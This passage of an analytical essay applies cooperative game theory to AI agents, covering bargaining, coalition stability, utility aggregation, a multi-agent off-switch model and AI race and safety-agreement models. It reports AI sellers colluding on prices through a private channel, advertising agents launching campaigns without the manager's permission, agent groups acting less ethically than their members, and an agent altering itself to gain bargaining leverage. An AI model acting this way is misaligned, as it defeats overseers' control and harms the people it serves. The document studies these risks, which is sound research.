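The bargaining doesn't reach the division in the core ($50, $40 and $30). Chatterjee and his colleagues found that when agents lose almost nothing by waiting, they all agree to work together, whoever proposes first, only if the whole group is worth at least as much per member as every smaller coalition. Here the whole group saves $40 per member, while agents 1 and 2 would save $45 each on their own. To meet the condition, the three-way order would have to save at least $135.

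The waste also depends on the first agreement being final. If agents 1 and 2 could reopen their agreement before ordering, they could let agent 3 in and share the extra $30 with it. Software agents can exchange proposals very quickly, so the case where delay causes almost no loss probably fits them better than people. A marketplace operator who wants to avoid this waste has a reason to let agents revise their agreements.

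### Groups that change strategy together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. A designer who checks only for this would overlook agreements like the one in Anthropic's simulated market, where sellers used a private channel to set minimum prices. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a *strong equilibrium* as a set of strategies in which no group of players can all gain by switching together.

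Ana and Ben's book swap has no strong equilibrium, because in its only Nash equilibrium both agents keep their books, and both would gain if they switched together to sending them.

Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a less demanding definition in 1987. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to withstand a group's plan to switch only if the group's members would stick to the plan rather than betray one another. Mutual keeping passes this test because an agreement to send both books would break down once each agent saw that it could keep its own.

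Even under this definition, some games have no equilibrium. Suppose any two of three agents can earn $100 together. If agents 1 and 2 take $50 each, agent 3 can offer agent 1 $60 and keep $40. Neither agent 1 nor agent 3 would gain by backing out of this deal alone, so it counts as a real threat to the original split, and every other split faces a similar threat. Agent 2 could then make agent 3 a better offer, which Chwe's farsighted agents would take into account, but this definition ignores it because agent 2 isn't in the group that switched.

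Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, prove that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, even if the players can act on shared signals. They therefore look for a plan that minimizes the largest average gain that any group's members could get by switching, and such a plan always exists. Using the average assumes that members can compensate one another.

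They use the prisoner's dilemma to show why strong equilibria can fail to exist, and their payoffs are those of the book swap divided by five. We can compare three plans for the swap:

| Plan | Most that one agent gains by switching alone | Average gain if both switch together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both send | 2 | 0 |
| Both keep | 0 | 2 |
| A coin toss decides which agent sends, and the other keeps | 0.5 | 0.5 |

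Under the coin toss, an agent that decides in advance to keep its book gets 1 instead of 0 in the half of cases where it would have had to send, an average gain of 0.5. If both agents switch to sending, their average payoff also rises by 0.5, from 2.5 to 3. No other plan gets the largest temptation below 0.5. The most stable plan in this sense therefore gives one owner both books and the other none, rather than having them swap.

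Liu and colleagues also calculate how much the players could gain if a designer tolerated some temptation. In the book swap, a plan that leaves no single agent any reason to switch gives the players an average payoff of 1. The average can rise to 2.5 if the designer tolerates a temptation of 0.5, and to the full 3 if the designer tolerates a temptation of 2. Tolerating temptation makes sense only if something outside the game, such as a deposit, offsets what an agent would gain by switching.

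The algorithm finds the most stable plan by setting up a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a plan for everybody, and the other looks for the group with the most to gain by abandoning it. Finding the most stable plan is NP-hard in general, even if agents can only switch individually. But the algorithm's running time grows exponentially only with how interdependent the agents' payoffs are, not with the number of agents. It would be manageable for forty agents in a line, each affected only by its neighbours, but not for forty sellers whose prices all affect one another.

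### Learned alliances and Diplomacy

Researchers were training agents to form coalitions before language models could negotiate. In 2020, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind showed that forming an alliance can be a social dilemma in a zero-sum game with more than two players. Two players can help each other at a third's expense, but each would do better by accepting help and giving none. Agents that learned by ordinary trial and error failed to form alliances until the researchers let them sign contracts that the game enforced.

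In the same year, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained agents to propose teams and ways to split the reward. The agents beat handwritten negotiating programs, and their splits were consistent with the fair divisions that cooperative game theory predicts. Their agreements were binding too, so neither experiment shows whether learning agents would keep their promises without an enforcer.

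In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make promises in private and then move at the same time, and nothing enforces the promises. Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played 40 online games against people in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Cicero was the only AI in each game, so its results show that an AI can work with human allies but are much weaker evidence about alliances among AI agents.

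Researchers have recently given language models other roles in coalitions. Guo, Wu and Yiu's survey of earlier research mentions a 2025 study in which Abhishek Kulkarni and colleagues used language models to detect coalitions in Diplomacy from what players wrote. In another 2025 study, Eyal Briman and colleagues used a model as a mediator to write compromise proposals for groups with different views.

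### An experiment with six language-model agents

Guo and colleagues made the language models themselves the players. Their six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, formed coalitions to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill, and a coalition's score for a skill was that of its best member. The value of a coalition S was

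v(S) = (average of its three skill scores) − 0.15 · |S|^1.3,

where |S| is the number of members and the second term is the cost of coordination. The members shared this value equally.

The theory allows for agents that make mistakes. An agent with an error margin of ε reliably picks the better of two coalitions when its payoffs from them differ by more than ε. Guo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than half the smallest difference between any two unequal payoffs, a Nash-stable division exists and agents moving one at a time will reach it. The proof also requires that more skilled agents always add at least as much value as less skilled ones, and that every move that benefits an agent raises the coalitions' total value.

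They put the smallest difference at about 0.08, which would require an error margin below about 0.04. They measured margins of 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of these models, as they acknowledge. But their own formula gives a smallest difference far below 0.08. The first GPT-4 agent's payoff with the second GPT-4 agent differs by only about 0.003 from its payoff with the first Claude agent, so the error margin would have to be below 0.002.

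A second result replaces the guarantee with a minimum probability, which depends on how consistently the agents answer when asked the same question again. It uses the logit choice rule, under which agents choose better options more often but not always. With five close decisions at 86% consistency, ten easy ones at 98%, and a 90% chance that consistent agents reach a stable division, the minimum is

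0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The 90% is an estimate from the experiment. The theory's formula for that factor gives 38%, which would lower the minimum to about 14%.

Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. In each round, every agent said whether it wanted to stay or move, and one agent moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. In one method, Coalition-of-Thought, the prompt took the agent through the members' skills, how well these complemented each other, the likely performance and the coordination overhead before it chose.

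| Method | Episodes counted as stable | Consistency of answers | Accuracy on the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random coalitions | 28.3% | Not measured | 58% |
| Join whichever coalition pays most now | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Ask the agent directly | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Ask it to reason step by step | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Take a majority vote over several attempts at reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
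| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

The prompt's wording made a large difference. The 73.2% is well above the theoretical minimum of 35%, but this is a weak test because any result between 35% and 100% would have passed.

A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues counted a division as stable if the agents declined to move when asked, even though the agents' answers often conflicted with their payoffs. In the paper's worked example, each agent gets 0.10 in a pair and 0.02 in a group of three, which is meant to show that larger coalitions can be worse. But by the formula, the same three agents would get 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 working alone, so none of them should join either coalition.

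The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. Each gets a payoff between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone, while members of the best pair get 0.19 each. Even two agents with perfect scores for every skill would get only about 0.32 each. Under all three hedonic definitions, the only stable division is therefore the one in which every agent works alone. Yet coalitions in the Coalition-of-Thought episodes averaged 2.1 members. Random coalitions counted as stable 28.3% of the time, although every agent works alone in only one of the 203 possible divisions. Agents that took the highest payoff should have ended up alone and stayed there every time, but that method scored 52.1%.

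The measured error margins can't explain this, because every agent would gain at least 0.33 by leaving its best possible pair, well above even Llama 3's margin of 0.22. A more likely explanation is that the agents didn't have the actual coordination cost. The prompt gave them the skill scores but asked them to estimate that cost themselves, and their estimates may have been low. They may also have given most weight to answering the questions correctly. If so, they were playing a different game from the one in the formula, and the experiment doesn't show whether they played it well.

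The percentages still measure how often the agents stopped wanting to move. Guo and colleagues found that this was very closely correlated with consistency across five of the methods, and they conclude that predictable agents matter more for stability than optimal ones. The correlation is partly built into the measure, because an agent that gives the same answer every time is more likely to keep declining to move. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same coalition because its answers kept changing. An observer might have mistaken this for a cycle like that of the three research agents, whose preferences never change. More consistent answers would stop the single agent's switching but not the research agents' cycle.

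Prompts that change an agent's stated preferences also make it harder to use those preferences to form teams or set prices. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) reports that standard auctions designed to reward honest bidding fail when language-model agents' valuations depend on the prompt.

Six-agent groups running only Claude or only GPT-4 settled into stable coalitions more often than mixed groups (81.2% and 78.5%, against 73.2%), but the mixed groups answered more questions correctly. Larger groups settled less often. With Coalition-of-Thought, the share of stable episodes fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. All the models date from 2024, and current ones may well give more consistent answers, so these rates are a poor guide to how often today's agents would settle.

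## Whether a coalition can be treated as one agent

Once the members of a coalition stop changing partners, a modeller can simplify the game by treating the coalition as one player. Economists do this with companies and political scientists with states, and Richard Stone did it in 1948 with two buyers who joined forces. The coalition then needs a payoff function. Shaki and colleagues set each guidance provider's payoff equal to the sum of its users' payoffs, but this was an assumption about providers. A coalition of agents with different operators may not behave as if it had a payoff function.

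### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that under certain conditions a coalition's payoff function has to be a weighted sum of its members'. Each member must maximise expected utility, and so must the coalition. They must all use the same probabilities. And whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the coalition must be indifferent too. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the coalition's utility is then

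u = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b,

where uᵢ is member i's utility, aᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. A weight could still be negative. To rule that out, we also have to require that the coalition prefers whatever all its members prefer.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben can adopt a plan that gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0, a plan that gives Ben 10 and Ana 0, or a compromise that gives them 5 each. If they toss a coin to choose between the one-sided plans, each has an expected utility of 5. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and the compromise, so the coalition must be too. An expected-utility maximiser values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so the coalition must value the compromise at the average of the one-sided plans. It can't value the compromise more highly for being equal. Applying the same reasoning to every gamble shows that the coalition's utility must be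 a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem does not specify the weights. It also does not specify what the numbers measure, so a change of units can change the result, as it did with Ana and Ben's delivery slot. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls doubts about whether the numbers measure well-being "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. A modeller who only wants to predict a company's choices can mostly ignore this problem, because the numbers then need only fit those choices.

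### Two agents and a cake

Harsanyi's theorem describes a coalition that already behaves like a single rational agent, but doesn't show that coalitions will behave this way. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that many coalitions would be foolish to try to act as one agent. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they consider merging into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, each slice adds more to the sum when Alice gets it, so she gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a one-cent discount on deliveries to Bob would lead it to give him all of it.

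Critics replied that this depends on the shape of the payoffs. Most people value a second slice less than the first. If Alice and Bob each value a share x of the cake at √x, the merged agent maximises the weighted sum w_A√x + w_B√(1 − x), which gives Alice the share x = w_A²/(w_A² + w_B²).

| Weights (Alice, Bob) | Alice's share if payoffs are proportional | Alice's share if payoffs are square roots |
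| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Any share is equally good | 50% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0% | 31% |

Companies that want money are closer to the proportional case. For the three shops that order packaging together, an equally weighted sum is just the total saving. Maximizing it correctly leads to the joint order that saves $120, but the sum is the same however the shops divide the $120. We can therefore treat the shops as one player when they deal with the supplier, but not when they divide the money, where we need something like the core or the Shapley value.

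The critics also argued that agents with proportional payoffs should be willing to risk getting nothing, as long as they agree before they know who will lose. Suppose the merged agent has $12 to spend on cakes for Alice and Bob. A cake costs $2 for one of them and $3 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes cost $2. If each gets $6 to spend, each receives 3 cakes or 2, an average of 2.5. If the whole $12 goes to the one whose cakes cost $2, each receives 6 cakes half the time, an average of 3. An agent that weights Alice and Bob equally would choose the second option.

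Ngo agreed with this reasoning but answered that such a deal is fragile because it gives both Alice and Bob a reason to lie about how much their cakes cost. If Alice's cakes cost $3 and she can pass them off as costing less than $2, she gets 4 cakes instead of none. If Bob's cakes turn out to be the more expensive ones, he gains by backing out. An outsider, such as a friend of Alice's, could also redirect the whole budget to her by offering cakes for her at $1.99.

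Two AI agents might be able to merge in a way that neither can back out of, by jointly supervising the construction of a successor, checking its program, handing over everything they control and shutting down. But they can't combine their goals in the successor if those goals exist only as patterns in neural networks that nobody can read. An agent could also change itself beforehand so that it suffers badly without cake, for example, and use this to bargain for a larger weight in the successor's goals. Two AI agents with unreadable goals are far from meeting the requirements of Harsanyi's theorem, while two companies that merge under one board, with audited accounts and a court to enforce the contract, come fairly close.

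### When the members expect different things

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that even a trustworthy joint agent shouldn't keep fixed weights if its owners disagree about the facts. In one example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will see a cake and then decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

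If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the split. No fixed weights can produce the bet, because a robot that gives Alice a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 always splits the cake, and one with more extreme weights gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour.

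The robot has to multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has since observed:

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ · Pᵢ(observations).

Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The robot now values giving Alice the whole cake at 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it at 20, and giving Bob the whole cake at 3, so it gives the whole cake to Alice.

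The weights the robot gives its owners, Alice and Bob, change according to Bayes' rule, as if it had started out thinking them equally likely to be right. Critch and Russell proved that a plan is Pareto optimal, by the owners' own estimates, exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the owners agree about the probabilities. Small disagreements can add up quickly. If Alice gives each of ten independent events a probability of 0.6, Bob gives each 0.4, and all ten happen, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.98. An outsider who had modelled the pair as one player with fixed goals would think its goals had changed.

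Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake, though. If the colours are equally likely, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, which is worse than splitting. Whatever the true odds, they get 30 between them from the bet and 40 from the split. So the theorem describes what the owners would sign, which may be bad for them. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from the disagreement. Bob might reasonably become less sure of green when he hears that Alice is 90% sure of red.

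### Giving up the independence axiom

Some coalitions want to be fair in a way that a weighted sum of their members' utilities can't represent. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the last delivery slot, and it is worth 10 to each. A coalition that weights them equally is indifferent between tossing a coin for the slot and giving it to Ana, while a coalition that wants to give both a fair chance prefers the coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

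Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of rational agents, responds by rejecting the *independence axiom* of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when both options come with the same chance of getting C instead. Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. With made-up numbers, their payoffs might be these:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
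| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice** | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The couple compare plans by multiplying their expected payoffs, as Nash proposed for two-person bargaining in 1950. If they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 4, a product of 8. Atlanta gives them 6 and 1, a product of 6. Suppose Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, and they need a plan in case he doesn't get it. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice an expected 2.8 and Bob 8.2, a product of about 23. Planning on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, a product of 17.6. They therefore plan on Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the likely case. Under the same rule, they would prefer a coin toss for the delivery slot and would split a cake evenly, even if each person's payoff were proportional to their share.

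The usual objection is that somebody could exploit the couple by charging them to change their plan. Once the job falls through, they plan to move to Atlanta, but a couple who had never considered California would pay to move to Boston instead. Garrabrant replies that they would turn down the offer because they keep to the plan they made in advance. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable.

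Critics have tried to explain the couple's choice without giving up the axiom. Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both better off, though Garrabrant assumes that no payment could make up for such a big decision. The couple could also treat "Boston after losing the job" and "Boston with no job in prospect" as different outcomes, so that an ordinary payoff function would fit their choices. But we can redescribe almost any behaviour in this way, so the axiom predicts very little if we defend it like this.

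### Coalitions as procedures

In Ngo's proposal, a coalition needn't have a payoff function. Its members could instead agree on a decision procedure, preferably one that makes honesty each member's best policy. He suggests different procedures for different problems, starting with sharing a cake, where one person divides it and the other chooses.

If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally and Bob chooses one, she is sure of half by her own estimate and Bob gets at least half by his, so neither has to trust the other. But the procedure rewards honesty less than Ngo suggests. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla. Alice values each half at 50, while Bob values the chocolate at 80 and the vanilla at 20. If Alice knows this, she can put just over five-eighths of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, which is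 worth just over 50 to him, and the other is worth almost 69 to Alice.

An auction can do better if the members can pay one another. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a delivery slot is worth 5 to Ana and 8 to Ben, and both bid honestly, Ben gets it for 5. Bidding 6 wouldn't lower his price, and if he bid 4, he would lose the slot and miss a gain of 3. Ana could win by bidding 9, but she would pay 8 for a slot worth 5 to her. Ngo would have a coalition's members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. For forecasts, he would use prediction markets, where members gain influence when they turn out to be right, much as Alice did when the cake was red.

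No later event can settle disagreements about goals, so Ngo would use voting for them. Suppose three agents have to choose among plans A, B and C.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1** | A | B | C |
| **Agent 2** | B | C | A |
| **Agent 3** | C | A | B |

Suppose a majority of a coalition's members prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. No payoff function can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the members vote between A and B first, A wins that vote but C wins the next, whereas if they vote between A and C first, B is the final winner.

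In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer X to Y if every member does, its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how the members rank those two, and no member may be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum because the sum also uses how strongly the members prefer one option to another. But if members report the strength of their own preferences, they have a reason to exaggerate.

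Ngo favours *random ballot* voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for weighing moral theories against each other. Each member names an option, and one ballot drawn at random determines the outcome. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the method produces a set of odds rather than a ranking. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so a member can't gain by naming anything but its favourite unless it has made a deal.

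Deals can benefit both voters. Suppose Alice's or Bob's vote is drawn at random to decide the outcome, with equal odds, and each gets 10 from their own favourite option and 0 from the other's. Each expects 5, so both gain by agreeing to vote for a compromise worth 7 to each. But Alice could also threaten to vote for an option worth −10 to Bob. Without a deal, he would then expect 0 instead of 5, so he might accept a much worse compromise.

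A coalition run by markets, auctions and votes can waste value. If Alice and Bob each control half the decisions, their choices may clash in ways that a single agent with both their goals would avoid. Some critics therefore expect capable agents to merge completely. Ngo replies that a complete merger often means giving one member power over the others, and that members will accept some waste to avoid this, as democratic countries do. He describes the theory as vague and tentative, and it remains a guess that such a coalition would act as if it had beliefs and goals of its own.

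### Preferences with gaps and cycles

Economists have a more exact theory of groups like the three voters. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) keep the independence axiom that Garrabrant rejects. They instead drop completeness (the group can compare any two options) and transitivity (a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). They point out that groups of distinct individuals routinely violate transitivity when they make decisions.

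The theory represents a group by a list of coalitions, each of which is a set of utility functions. In one form of it, the group ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q if at least one coalition on the list agrees unanimously, that is, if

max_U min_{u∈U} [E_p(u) − E_q(u)] ≥ 0,

where U is a coalition on the list, u is the utility function of one of its members, and E_p(u) is that member's expected utility from p.

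If the list contains every pair of the three voters, the group follows the majority, even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. If it contains only the coalition of all three, the group can't rank any two of the plans, because at least one voter always objects. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) studies preferences that require this kind of unanimity. If the list contains a single coalition with a single utility function, the result is the standard theory, as *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes for a closely related model.

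A group that needs unanimity will tend to carry on with what it is already doing, like a company whose two owners must both sign every contract. Hara and colleagues show that it is still possible to answer questions such as whether a game has a Nash equilibrium. A modeller can therefore count such a group as one player, but can't give it a payoff table, because no single set of numbers can represent preferences that leave some options unranked or run in a cycle.

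### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A group whose members all want the same thing can also behave unlike any of them. In the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what its operator wants often does best to wait for permission. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether several such agents would still wait when they worked side by side. They call an agent *corrigible* if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting without permission or switching itself off.

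In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and share the marketing manager's goal of making money for the firm. Each thinks that, if run alone, its own campaign would earn 0.48 on average and the other's would lose 0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each would have earned alone. The table gives what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first.

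| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 has switched off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 would also wait if agent 1 had switched off. Yet in the only equilibrium without randomisation, both launch without permission. If both waited, the manager could run agent 2's campaign alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 launches to prevent this, and agent 2 then does best to launch as well. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

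With bell-shaped beliefs like these, an agent waits if the size of its expected gain is at most σ²/2β, where σ² is the variance of its belief and β measures how error-prone the manager is (here 1). When agent 1 is alone, its expected gain of 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's campaign adds only 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The expected gain falls to 0.384, but the variance falls much further, to 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so agent 1 launches without asking. If we replace 0.48 with any figure between 0.3 and 0.5, each agent still waits when alone, and launching together is still an equilibrium.

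Agrawal and colleagues proved that corrigible agents remain corrigible together if their results simply add up, because each campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the other agent does. The firm could try to achieve this by giving each campaign its own budget. But the guarantee can fail if the results don't quite add up. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects a gain of 0.4 will launch once the other has launched, because the total of 0.55 is above the limit.

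Agrawal and colleagues' definition of a corrigible group is strict, since a single bad equilibrium is enough to fail it. An earlier version of their paper describes two nations' cyber-defence systems that get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so this group fails the test even though it might always wait in practice. The agents in the model also choose at the same time without communicating, though one message might be enough to get both systems to wait.

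Treating the two advertising agents as one would have hidden the problem. A single agent with the average of their beliefs would expect each campaign to earn nothing, be very unsure, and ask the manager.

Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can lack properties all its members have, and can have properties, such as dangerous capabilities, that none of them has. He cites research by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did as a single agent. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may make each member worse, or that we can regard the group itself as an agent that is less well aligned than its members. The second description fits the advertising agents. Neither changed its goals or beliefs, so a developer who tested each of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

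## Races and safety agreements among AI developers

If being first is valuable and safety work takes time, each company or state that builds AI may cut its safety work to get ahead, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. Models of this race usually treat a company or state as one player, which is a simplification because its leaders may disagree about how much risk to take.

### Cutting safety to win

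*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

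Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε, an average loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

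s = μ/(en),

and the teams choose full safety if this formula gives 1 or more. More rivals reduce safety because a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before. More enmity reduces safety because losing is worse. A larger μ increases safety, because capability then decides more of the race.

The result depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the best team's safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second-best. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below s. It would then get at most s − Δ, instead of the s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level that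 keeps the leader ahead is 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

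Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if capability matters little and enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement between the teams would need.

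### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned others the highest payoffs. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, the income that developers earn along the way hardly matters. If the prize is worth 1 per unit of time at the safe speed, two safe developers get 1/2 each on average, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)v/2 each. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/v.

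Safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is higher than that. A safe developer gets 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, which wins the whole prize. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)v against a safe one and (1 − p)v/2 against another unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, being safe has the higher expected payoff only when 1/2 > (1 − p) · 3v/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3v).

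With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they learn to be unsafe even though they would all do better by being safe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation would lower their average payoff. Adding developers widens the range in which a short race needs regulation. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, Han and colleagues find that developers can be so cautious that they lower their own payoffs, and that less monitoring can then raise them.

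These recommendations depend heavily on whose payoffs count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They found the same thresholds for short races when one developer's disaster also harms its rivals, but they still didn't count people outside the race. By their measure, it is best to leave the developers alone when the chance of disaster is 30%, which would be a bad rule for anyone who would suffer from the disaster without sharing the prize.

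### Agreements that also benefit outsiders

Developers could try to solve the problem themselves by agreeing to hold back, but a safer race also benefits developers that don't sign. Suppose there are six developers, and each one that holds back adds 1 to every developer's payoff, including its own, but gives up 2.5. Holding back leaves a developer 1.5 worse off whatever the others do, so without an agreement nobody holds back and everybody gets 0. If all six held back, each would get 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

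Now let each developer decide whether to join an agreement, whose members then do whatever is best for them jointly.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | No outsiders | 5 |

Two members wouldn't hold back, because each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Three members would, because each would get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined the three would get 1.5 instead of 3. The agreement of three is therefore stable, and in any larger one a member gains by leaving. The six developers get 10.5 in total, half of the 21 they would get if all of them held back. Every developer would rather be one of the three outsiders, and the model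 doesn't determine which three will be.

This way of testing an agreement comes from research on price cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) called a cartel *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining. Members of a cartel produce less to keep the price up, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price, so outsiders always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had noticed this problem in 1950, when he wrote that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". d'Aspremont and colleagues nevertheless proved that at least one cartel is stable whenever the number of firms is finite. In their numerical example, whenever there are more than three firms, the only stable cartel has three members.

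*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used the same approach for treaties, which no third party can enforce. The six developers are a case of the model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998). In that model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each player. Here the ratio is 2.5/1, which gives three members. The agreement includes everybody only when there is little to gain from it. If restraint cost 5.5 instead of 2.5, all six developers would join, but each would gain only 0.5.

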